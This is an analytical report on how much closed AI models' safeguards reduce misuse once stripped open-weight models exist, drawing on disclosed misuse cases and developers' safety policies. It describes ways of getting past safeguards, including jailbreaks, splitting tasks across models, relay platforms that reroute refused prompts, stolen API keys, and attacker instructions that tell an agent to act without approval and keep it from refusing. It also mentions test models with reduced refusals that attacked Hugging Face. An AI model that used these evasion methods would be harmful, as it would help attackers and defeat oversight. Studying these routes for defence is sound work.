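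Switching models takes time, and moving from a closed model to an open one may take longer than moving between two closed ones. O should already include this time. For example, a group that would score 50 with an open model over ten weeks might spend one of those weeks setting it up. If its score is proportional to the time left, it scores 45, the figure in the table. But the group only has to do most of the setup once, so on its next attack O rises to about 50 and safeguard value falls from 15 to about 10.

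Attackers can get more help by splitting a task among several models than by using any one of them. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested models from 2024 and found that one pair together produced deliberately vulnerable code 43% of the time, while neither model exceeded about 3% alone. This was the largest gain among the pairs tested, and some others gained only a few percentage points. Another language model graded the results.

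To include combinations, an assessor has to change both scores in the subtraction. Suppose the mid-tier group gets 52 from using the guarded closed model and the stripped open one together, instead of 45 from the open one alone. If C stayed at 60, safeguard value would fall from 15 to 8. But the group could also combine the models if the closed one had no safeguards, and might then get 64 instead of 60, so safeguard value would be 64 − 52 = 12. Combining models can raise safeguard value if it adds more to the score without safeguards than to the score with them, and lower it if it adds less.

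They do weaken the evidence from refusal tests. Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can contribute to harm without producing a harmful answer. An assessor who estimates S from refusal rates alone will set it too low, because those rates don't count the help a model gives through harmless answers.

### What a closed service can do besides refuse

A score from 0 to 100 on one task doesn't measure how monitoring, identity checks and account bans affect the attacker along the way. With open weights, nobody can apply these measures to every copy, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers struggle even to track where the copies go and how people use them.

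A group that tries the closed model before falling back on an open one may therefore give itself away. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the developer notices and investigators then stop the plan. The group's average outcome is then 0.8 × 45 = 36, and the value of the safeguards rises from 15 to 24. A careful group would go straight to the open model to avoid this risk, which brings the value back to 15. Detection works best against people who don't realize they could be detected, or who need the closed model for part of the task.

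Account bans and records also matter after the first attempt. A ban forces the attacker to find another identity and start again, perhaps in the middle of an operation. Records can help investigators establish what the attacker asked for and when, whereas a developer has no record of requests to a model running on the attacker's own machine. Assessors can rarely quantify these effects, so listing them beside the calculated value is better than raising the value by a guess.

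The formula also leaves out the drawbacks of safeguards, which sometimes block defenders, as Hugging Face discovered during its investigation in July. Some safeguards exist for reasons other than stopping attackers. Williams and colleagues point out that harm from bad health advice, or from models that encourage self-harm, probably grows with the number of people exposed. An unsafe competitor doesn't reduce that harm, so a low safeguard value against attackers is no reason to drop these protections.

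### The same question asked about open models

NTIA's 2024 report examines marginal risk, which is how much risk open models add to what already exists. Asking what closed-model safeguards add, given that open models exist, reverses that question. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) provide a framework for assessing marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The word "marginal" has caused confusion, and they explained in a reply to a reader on the newsletter AI as Normal Technology that they meant risk by comparison, not small risk.

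An open model's marginal risk and the value that closed-model safeguards keep when it is available as a fallback add up to the value the safeguards would have if no open model existed. In the illustrative case, a mid-tier group with only the guarded closed model gets 25. An open model raises this to 45, so its marginal risk is 20 points. The safeguards keep a value of 15, which makes the total 35. For the novice the sum is 5 + 25 = 30, and for the state programme it is 2 + 8 = 10. The more risk an open model adds on a task, the more value it takes from the closed model's safeguards, so anyone who argues that the added risk is large is also arguing that the lost value is large.

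Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for a complete assessment:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society can defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

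The formula covers the first, second and fourth steps. It treats defences as fixed, so the assessor has to consider separately what defenders do during a delay. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, because its safeguards may fail. In the formula, this means measuring S instead of setting it to zero.

In one case, Kapoor and colleagues examined software that finds security flaws automatically. Attackers already had such tools, defenders could use them too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated this work with open models. They concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. They also observed that looking for flaws isn't necessarily misuse, so even a closed service would struggle to tell attackers from legitimate users. That limits how low S can go for hacking unless the developer also turns defenders away.

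The 2024 conclusion rested on three stated assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Project Glasswing supports the first assumption, at least for its partners. The third looks weaker now that experts have used an open model to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and build an attack from them. An assessor can therefore use the same six steps and still reject the 2024 conclusion.

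Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of the misuse of open models and judged the risk analysis incomplete in six. They also say their own framework doesn't weigh an open model's benefits against its risks, can't cover dangers nobody has thought of, and doesn't make the companies and platforms involved act together.

### Objections to reasoning at the margin

The LessWrong post *Marginal risk is BS* attacks the way developers use this logic. It argues that if a laboratory is so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, its conduct doesn't become acceptable because a second laboratory is equally careless. The post adds that a company can stay within any limit on added risk by taking smaller steps, and that if ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%.

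A commenter on the post calculated the odds for a much larger danger. Suppose each of several developers independently has an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, and there is a 90% chance that the first to succeed built it unsafely. With two developers, the chance of disaster is (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9, or 86.4%. With three, it is 89.3%. The third developer adds less than 3 percentage points because the first two already account for most of the risk.

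This was meant to correct the post's arithmetic, but it also shows what is wrong with excusing each contributor separately. The same problem arises with open models. If two of them would each give the mid-tier group a result of 45, removing either one changes nothing, so each has a marginal risk of zero. Removing both would lower the result to 25. Assessing the models one at a time would therefore miss the 20 points they account for together.

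Williams and colleagues compare this problem to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal disease. Each mine's owner can truthfully claim that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable.

Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, at least six developers had written comparisons with competitors into their safety policies. OpenAI's policy allowed it to reduce its safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. To do so, OpenAI had to rigorously confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind's policy noted that some measures lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

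That last claim is correct as a description, and the mid-tier case shows why. As a rule for behaviour, it lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone, which Williams and colleagues call a "race to the bottom". It also requires developers to judge a competitor's abilities and safeguards from outside, when they find it hard to measure even their own. Despite these objections, 15 may still be the right estimate of what safeguards currently take from the group, but a small estimate doesn't entitle a developer to remove them, particularly when the same safeguards take 25 from a novice.

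OpenAI's test of gpt-oss had a related weakness, since each new model can pass such a comparison by adding only a little risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, calls the resulting gradual rise in risk "risk creep". Suppose a regulator accepts any open model that adds less than 5 points to a group's result. Five releases that each add 4 points would all pass, but together they would raise the result by 20 points. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* also objected that OpenAI's comparison relied on a moving target.

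A fixed baseline avoids this. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. Fixed baselines also have a drawback, according to the Frontier Model Forum, because a developer that uses one may fall behind less careful rivals while the risk rises anyway.

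An assessor can report both differences. For the mid-tier group, C − B is 40 points, which is how much the unguarded closed model adds to what the group could do without AI. C − O is 15 points, which is the most the closed model's safeguards can withhold while the open model is available. If a developer reports only C − O, a fall from 15 to 5 could mean that the closed model has become less dangerous or that open models have become more dangerous. If B hasn't changed, C − B shows which happened, because it falls in the first case and stays at 40 in the second.

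## What attackers have been seen to use

The scores for the four illustrative attackers are invented, but the behaviour of real attackers gives some idea of the true scores. A capable group can use a closed model with its safeguards on and get a result of S, or run an open model with its safeguards removed and get a result of O. If the open model worked just as well, the group would have little reason to risk detection on a closed service, because no provider can monitor the open model.

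When a capable group stays on a closed service, O is probably lower than S for that group, but the safeguards may still have little effect on it. Suppose the group would get 60 points from the closed model without safeguards and 45 from the open one. If it can still get 50 from the guarded model through jailbreaks and careful wording, it stays, and the safeguards reduce what it gets by 10 points. If better filters cut the 50 to 25, it moves to the open model, and the safeguards reduce what it gets by 15. Attackers who leave because of refusals are therefore better evidence that safeguards matter than attackers who stay.

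### Espionage and extortion with Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a campaign known as GTG-1002, in which a suspected Chinese state group used Claude to automate espionage. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), every class of attacker the company investigated has since adopted the same way of working, but people still choose the targets and review what the AI agents steal. Kumar's *Anthropic AI Misuse by Chinese Hackers*, an article on a security company's blog, therefore probably goes too far in describing agents that plan and carry out attacks without human involvement.

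A state group could afford to run any open model privately, yet this one used a service that an American company monitors. That is fair evidence that no open model worked as well for this purpose in 2025. UK AISI estimated that open models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones in hacking that year.

Anthropic's later cases include criminals and individuals.

| Attacker | Targets and results | What Claude did |
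|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Built hacking tools and rebuilt them when security software detected them |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective | Took over a terabyte of data from one technology provider | Nearly all the work in one theft that reached about 200 companies |
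| Chinese-speaking espionage group, including two undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations and took student data from an education company | Searched security products for unknown flaws and wrote exploits |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, mostly linked to European politics | Helped develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw |

Anthropic chose these cases as its most notable, so they don't represent typical misuse. But they include people close to a mid-tier group in skill and resources, such as the undergraduates and the hacktivist. The security company Hunt.io found a similar pattern without relying on Anthropic's records. In July 2026 it described a Chinese-speaking operator who used DeepSeek and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for intrusions in four countries. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and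 Education Systems* (2026) describes a second campaign that also relied on commercial AI models but had different tools and targets.

Anthropic disrupted these operations between December 2025 and August 2026, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights only at the end of August. Before then, the available open models were weaker at long attacks than the Opus models of the time. The attackers' choice of Claude fits the view that open models were not yet a full substitute. The cases came too early to show whether the same groups would still choose Claude over GLM-5.3, which would be more useful for an assessor to know.

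All the hacking cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, and points to their additional safeguards as an explanation. But attackers may have lacked access to Mythos, which Anthropic restricts, or Anthropic may have missed their activity. If the safeguards are the reason, they kept these groups from using anything better than Opus until an open model caught up.

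A Russian-speaking criminal group that had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial platforms attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and it tried more than a dozen routes without success. A group with that much skill could presumably have run a large open model instead, so it must have expected much more from the unreleased one.

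### Stolen access, convenience and habit

Using a closed service is less risky for an attacker who logs in as someone else. Customers' programs access an AI service with an API key, a kind of password, and criminals steal these keys in large numbers. Anthropic says thieves benefit because the key can be resold, the victim pays for the computing, and the activity appears to be the victim's. The hacktivist worked for a month using only stolen keys. In one ShinyHunters case, the attackers used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

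Renting the hardware for a private copy of GLM-5.3 costs $5,000 to $9,000 for a working month, while a thief with a stolen API key gets the computing for free. The stolen key also gets around identity checks and makes a ban matter less, because the thief can switch to another key. It doesn't remove the model's refusals or filters, and the provider can still read the requests.

In October 2026, the security company Symantec described attackers who looked for other people's model servers. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that Symantec caught them with a honeypot, a decoy posing as an unprotected AI service. The attackers sent the decoy their agent's full instructions, expecting a working model to carry them out. The instructions directed the model to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval, finding targets,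 stealing databases and passwords, and installing cryptocurrency-mining software. They also included text meant to keep the model from refusing.

That text suggests the attackers expected to find models that still refused. A group that had its own model with the safeguards removed would need neither the text nor a stranger's server. But the case doesn't show that the attackers preferred closed models, because the agent targeted self-hosted servers as well as gateways to companies' paid accounts. Symantec says the attackers wanted to save money, stay anonymous and avoid bans.

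Two other security companies saw similar activity. In June 2026, Sysdig observed an attacker using exposed model servers to run an automated hacking tool, and Zenity Labs captured agents' instructions with its own sensors. Sysdig cites a count of about 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program for hosting open models. Many probably run small models, since people often use Ollama on ordinary computers. An attacker who uses one of these servers pays nothing but can't count on getting a strong model.

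Attackers probably also use closed services out of convenience and habit. A closed service needs no installation or maintenance, and attackers may already use it for legitimate work. One of Anthropic's weapons cases involved a small freelance team in Russia that used Claude to write software for an attack drone swarm. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, which used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

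Attackers can also get help that a model's refusal rate doesn't count. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance malware, but the developer got some help by splitting the work into small, harmless-looking tasks, which the safeguards handled less consistently.

### The biological cases

Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure also covers five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the users were working scientists, and that Anthropic can't assert they meant any harm. The cases show that some professionals find Claude useful for dangerous research. They provide very little evidence about novices, or about whether anyone is trying to build a weapon.

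*Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. Anthropic's biological safety filter blocked the request in May 2026.

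The request had come through an intermediary platform, which let users get around Claude's regional restrictions. When Claude rejected a prompt, the platform automatically passed it to other models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator later regained access under new identities.

This is the clearest documented example of a fallback, although Singh does not say whether the other models were open-weight or stripped, or how good their answers were. The calculation allowed for time lost in switching models, but a platform that reroutes each refused request almost eliminates that loss. Users can then take whatever help Claude will give and use other models only for the rest.

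In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals and spreads through the air. Anthropic's filters kept the researcher from using its most capable models, so the researcher used weaker ones. An attacker's next best option can therefore be an older model from the same company, and an assessor should include this in S.

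### Signs of a move to open models

In December 2025, SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, predicted in *LLMs & Ransomware* that top-tier criminals would turn to models they host themselves over the next one to two years. It argued that such models give attackers more control, have fewer restrictions and send less information to a provider. But it described early ransomware built around AI models as proof-of-concept work that could be clunky. It also expected criminals to sell tools that try another provider whenever one model refuses, which is close to what the intermediary platform did in the chikungunya case.

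Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) concludes that attackers increasingly run models without safeguards on their own machines, and so have less need to ask for help or buy access on forums. The company, which sells information about criminal forums, collected more than 22 million posts on illicit uses of AI between January and June 2026.

The posts are good evidence that criminals are interested in AI, but weaker evidence of what they run in private, because one advertisement can appear thousands of times and sellers exaggerate. Flashpoint also groups stripped models with tools that get around the safeguards of commercial services, so its findings don't show how many criminals have left those services. Flashpoint doesn't name any attack carried out with a stripped model.

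Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, another security company, reported the closest case to a mid-tier group relying on an open-weight model. An attacker in Zhuhai, China, who claims to be a security researcher, used DeepSeek to choose targets and try exploits automatically. The attacker used the model through DeepSeek's own service rather than self-hosting it, and had a jailbreak available. No one has shown that the model's safeguards had been removed.

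OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believes belonged to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks refusals like these probably pushed the attacker towards DeepSeek. If so, safeguards lowered S until an open-weight model became the better option. But the evidence is indirect, because Unit 42 recovered no conversations with OpenAI's model.

The attacker gained little from the switch in the one automated session that Unit 42 recovered. DeepSeek found several servers running vulnerable software but couldn't break into any of them, because the exploits only worked with settings the servers didn't have. The same person did much better with attacks run by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems.

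Unit 42 is less sceptical about the automated part, which it says did hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in minutes. But DeepSeek sampled only about 100 addresses when searching for its second type of target, and probed around 40 of them, mainly to check the software version. Hundreds of hours means at least 200, or about five hours for each address probed, which is far too long for a check that a simple script can do. The session shows that an agent can move on to new targets without help, but it doesn't support the claimed time saving.

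In one case in Anthropic's disclosure, a military researcher in China used Claude to build software for jamming radar and planning attacks on air defences, and connected the software to a self-hosted model on an internal network. This suggests that people can use a closed model to help build a system that later runs on a private model instead.

None of these cases is a confirmed attack by a mid-tier group using a stripped model. Such an attack may still have happened, since even a victim who reports a break-in may not know which model the attacker used.

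### Why private use rarely comes to light

Most evidence about criminals' use of AI comes from companies that run closed models, and they can see only their own users. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. All 832 used Claude, so the analysis can't show what share of attackers use Claude or run their own models. According to CBS News, the biological cases came to light partly because Anthropic controls the system Claude runs on. Z.ai gets no record of what someone does with a private copy of GLM-5.3.

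SentinelLABS acknowledges that this severely limits what researchers know. Besides the providers, its main source is the occasional victim who finds traces of AI use after a break-in. Attackers also sometimes expose themselves. In the case Unit 42 studied, the agent accidentally made the attacker's whole working directory public, but a careful group wouldn't appear in this evidence.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the bias could be. Suppose 100 groups use AI in attacks, 50 on closed services and 50 with private stripped models. If providers catch and describe 20% of the groups on their services, the public hears of 10 cases. If investigators have only a 1% chance of tracing each private group, there is a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that they find none, so the lack of a confirmed case would be almost no evidence of how common private use is. If the chance of tracing each group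 were 10%, the chance of finding none would be only 0.5%, and the lack of a case would be strong evidence that private use is rare.

Data collected by targets avoids the providers' bias. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a decoy server that tried to tell AI agents from other attackers by planting instructions that only a language model would be likely to follow and timing the attacker's responses. In about three months the server recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts, of which 8 may have come from AI agents, or roughly one in a million. That rate is nearly two years old and certainly out of date. The method could also catch an agent running on a private model, but detecting an agent doesn't reveal which model it uses or whether anyone has removed that model's refusals.

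Symantec's decoy captured the agent's instructions in full, but it attracts only attackers who want to use someone else's model. A group that runs its own model has no reason to contact the decoy.

### The October flaws and Lambert's reassessment

In the second half of October 2026, several severe software flaws became public within about a week, and some commentators called the month "Black October". The most serious was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language used by around 70% of websites. Judging whether open models have made hacking more dangerous requires knowing which models, if any, were involved.

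Defenders used closed models to help find the PHP2Shell flaws. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that the AI firm Calif found them with OpenAI's frontier models, and that Google's security company Wiz found them with in-house models. Details of the flaws leaked before a fix was ready, and attackers could then work from those details.

The attacks are harder to trace to a particular model. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* describes a campaign that took control of 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Dream Research, which uncovered the campaign, saw signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' systems but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. Nobody has publicly linked the campaign to a specific model, open or closed.

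Hacktron, a security company, also tested how well models could adapt a PHP2Shell exploit to a new target. Frontier models did it in hours, while the open models it tested failed. An exploit for this flaw rarely works on a second target without being adapted. This makes adaptation a threshold task, on which a closed model's safeguards could still withhold a great deal. The result comes from one company's test of one flaw, and Hacktron expects the gap to narrow.

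Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos had become open-weight in April. He considered GLM-5.3 the first open model at that level, and more than a month after its release he saw little public evidence of change. He expected more incidents, but thought open models would accelerate existing risks rather than create a new kind of danger. He described warnings about open models as a falsifiable prediction of unprecedented harm, and thought the prediction would probably fail.

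Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by this but admits he is nervous and notes he is not a cybersecurity expert. He now thinks that "fine" may understate what it takes to change how the whole industry works with software. He still thinks that causing real harm takes much more than finding a flaw. For example, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from Firefox users, but an attacker would still have to get victims to visit it.

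The response to PHP2Shell partly supports him. Wiz counted about 67% fewer exposed machines with the flaw after a week, and had seen no complete, successful attack in its own data. But nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one vulnerable machine. In Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly warns that confirmed break-ins usually surface weeks or months later. The absence of confirmed break-ins using GLM-5.3 in the month after its release is therefore weak evidence that no attacker used it.

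Another weakness of Lambert's comparison with April is that GLM-5.3 came out nearly five months after Anthropic had given selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. If Mythos had become open-weight in April, attackers would have had it at the same time as the defenders. A mild outcome after August may mean that such models are less dangerous than people feared, in which case Mythos's safeguards prevented little harm. Or the delay may have given defenders enough time, which would mean the safeguards prevented a good deal. Telling which is true would require knowing how many of the flaws defenders fixed before GLM-5.3 came out and whether attackers later tried to use those same flaws.

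## What developers, hosts and governments can do with the estimate

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power rely on safety cases, and AI developers are beginning to write them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, reports that the company was still working towards them, because each new level of ability makes a model's behaviour more complex. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, or from staff use to public release.

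Both documents are mainly about models that misbehave without anyone asking them to. A claim about misuse needs the same kind of argument, but "our safeguards prevent misuse" is too vague to argue for. It could mean that the safeguards prevent all misuse, which one successful jailbreak would refute, or something so loose that almost any result would fit it.

### Rewriting the claim

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous abilities, lists three claims about malicious users that a safety argument can include: the model refuses to help them and resists jailbreaks, monitoring catches them before they do too much harm, or only trustworthy people get access. All three concern S, the attacker's result with the guarded closed model, and leave out O, the result with a stripped open model, even though O limits what the safeguards can achieve.

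A more useful claim might read as follows, using the invented scores for the mid-tier group:

> The safeguards on model X lower a team's chance of taking over a network of 20 machines from 60% to 45%, if the team has up to five people with working hacking skills, $10,000 and three months. The claim assumes that the team can run GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. It expires on 31 March 2027, or earlier if a listed event occurs.

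The second figure is 45% because the team would switch to GLM-5.3. The guarded model alone would give the team only 25%. A real claim would also need a margin of error.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, shows how to specify an attacker. One threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns a team that wants to make new ones and has, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The first attacker is more skilled than this report's novice, and the second is richer than its mid-tier group, so an assessor can't apply a finding about either unchanged to the attackers in this report.

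The field an estimate covers matters as much. A developer shouldn't use a four-month lag in hacking to support a claim about biology, or the reverse. Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage their developers, and one for automated research. It has none for hacking, where the evidence on open models is strongest.

The comparison also needs a stated baseline and date. For its first threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that their products won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't specify what "more likely" is relative to. If the baseline is whatever else is available, the case gets easier to make every time an open model improves, even if the safeguards stay the same. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests a fixed baseline, a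 world with only the best AI models of 2023. The difference from that baseline is close to C − B, the difference between the unguarded model and no AI, and it doesn't shrink when someone publishes a better open model.

### When to reopen the case

In the summer of 2026 the best open model for hacking changed twice in under three months, from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 and then to GLM-5.3. A safety case that named GLM-5.2 would soon have been out of date, and a yearly review would have missed both changes.

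Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It publishes an update sooner if it releases a significantly more capable model, or finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. OpenAI's framework applies to new frontier models and to major changes in how the company offers an existing one, such as publishing its weights. OpenAI also promises a review if it finds evidence that its safeguards aren't working. Neither company lists another developer's open-weight release as a reason for a new assessment, though such a release is what would most likely raise O.

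Reopening the case for every new open model would be wasteful, so the developer should work out in advance how far O would have to rise before its claim fails. Suppose the developer claims that its safeguards lower the mid-tier group's result by at least 10 points. With C at 60, the claim fails once O passes 50, 5 points above the group's present result. The developer could first give a new open model a short test at the step where GLM-5.3 usually fails. If the new model does no better on this or a general hacking test, the claim can stand until it expires. If it does clearly better, the developer should repeat the full comparison.

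O can rise without a new model. Someone may start selling access to a stripped copy, compress one enough to run on a home computer, or fine-tune one for hacking. Easy access to a hosted copy removes most of the safeguards' value against a novice, so a claim about novices should state that it no longer holds once such access exists.

A new jailbreak raises S, but how high S must rise before this matters depends on the attacker. The mid-tier group already gets 45 from the open model, so the jailbreak makes no difference to them until S passes 45. For the novice without hosted access, the threshold is 15. One safety case may therefore need two claims that expire under different conditions.

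### Clauses about other developers' models

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards after a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar ones. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced that version, repeats the conditions, including that overall risk must not rise meaningfully and that OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause at the time.

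The last condition is easy to meet when the other system is an open-weight model. Anyone can remove that model's refusals and run it without filters, so almost any safeguard on a closed model is more protective. Nearly all of the constraint therefore has to come from the condition that overall risk must not rise.

The framework also lets OpenAI take other developers into account without announcing it publicly. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and their published safeguards. An assessor should therefore ask OpenAI whether open models influenced an ordinary release decision, even if the company never formally used the clause.

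Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but the company was still applying it two weeks later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for hacking, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A rival would have to reach a comparable level before the clause could justify weaker safeguards on Astra. GLM-5.3 did far worse than Astra on Irregular's long attacks, so it is poor grounds for weakening Astra's safeguards.

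Anthropic's policy has no similar clause for lowering a particular safeguard, and the company says it will keep or improve its current protections against known chemical and biological weapons. But if the risk from the whole industry is high, Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add relatively little to that risk. It must then publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

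If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it has committed to match or exceed their protections, and to delay its own models until it can. "Highly capable" here means able to automate AI research, so the commitment doesn't cover an ordinary improvement in hacking. It also doesn't apply if even one of these competitors can't show that the risk is contained.

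### Whether safeguards should fall when rivals' do

The first argument for such clauses is that a safeguard that hinders no attacker still blocks some users' legitimate requests, slows the service and costs money to run. If an assessor really found that a safeguard's value was zero for every attacker, keeping it would be hard to defend. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research. This argument goes further than Google DeepMind's remark that some measures need industry-wide adoption.

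A promise that a company won't keep also gives outsiders false confidence. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, considers it better on balance to be honest about such constraints. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which defends Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, argues that earlier versions had always allowed the company to drop key commitments if others didn't adopt similar ones. One commenter on the post disagrees, saying that the earlier text read as an unconditional promise and that making it conditional was a massive change. An assessor can check whether the current text states its conditions without settling this dispute.

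The main objection is that each developer can cite the others to justify weakening its own commitments. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to do this. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk makes this easier, because it refers to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Those risks may be unavoidable for Anthropic, but the company whose systems pose them could avoid them, and that company can also call the risks from Anthropic's systems unavoidable.

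For example, suppose two developers, A and B, offer equally capable closed models. The illustrative novice would get 40 from either one without safeguards, 10 from either one with them, and 15 from an open model. If A relaxes its safeguards so that the novice gets 30 from its model, the value of B's safeguards falls from 40 − 15 = 25 to 40 − 30 = 10. B can then truthfully report that its safeguards add much less than before, and relax them too.

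OpenAI's condition on overall risk should stop A at the first step, since A's decision doubles the novice's result from 15 to 30. It would not stop A if A considered only the mid-tier group, which already gets 45 from the open model and so gains nothing when A's model starts to give it 30. Such conditions are therefore much safer if the developer has to calculate the risk separately for each type of attacker and publish the results before lowering any safeguards.

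Common rules would remove some of the competitive pressure. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed shared standards that would require companies to show adequate safeguards each time a model passes a set level of ability. OpenAI argues that this would let development continue without putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the standards. If they applied only to developers of closed models, they could keep S low but would not affect O.

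### The argument over releasing weights

On 27 July 2026, technology companies published a letter defending open weights. More than 70 companies signed it, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to CBS News. They accepted that open models carry "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit such models. They argued mainly that open models make advanced AI more accessible, let people find and fix vulnerabilities, and give defenders tools comparable to those attackers use.

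Anthropic didn't sign. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the claim that open weights help people build safeguards. He wrote that he thought it "at least as likely" that open weights would make this harder.

Each side has some support. Much of what researchers know about how refusal works comes from models whose weights they could examine, and Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible. But this research has so far produced better ways to remove refusals than to protect them. Finding a flaw in an open model also doesn't fix the copies people already have. Mindgard, a security company, jailbroke Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and reported the jailbreak to Moonshot, but told CBS News that it had received no answer. Even if Moonshot had fixed the flaw quickly, the fix would have reached only people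 who downloaded a new version, whereas a fix to a closed model changes S for everyone at once.

The argument about defenders is stronger, because of what happened at Hugging Face in July. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes the company's account. To reconstruct the attack, its staff had to submit large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. The closed models' safeguards blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then successfully used GLM-5.2 on its own machines. OpenAI's attacking models were running with reduced refusals for a test, so in the calculation's terms the attacker had C, while the defenders got S and had to fall back on O.

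The same formula can therefore measure how much safeguards hinder a defender. Suppose the investigators' scores were the same as the mid-tier group's: 60 with an unguarded closed model, 25 with a guarded one and 45 with an open one. The safeguards would lower their score by 35 points if there were no open models, but by only 15 with GLM-5.2 available. Open models reduce both this loss and the safeguards' value against attackers, because either group can use an open model instead of the guarded one.

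A developer can reduce that burden on defenders without publishing weights by giving approved defenders a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's policy already lets the company exempt trusted users from some filters. Such access raises S for defenders but not for attackers, unless they join the programme under a false identity or steal an approved user's account. But the Hugging Face attacker moved through several internal systems over a weekend, so approval helps only if a company has it before an attack. Small organisations are the least likely to have applied.

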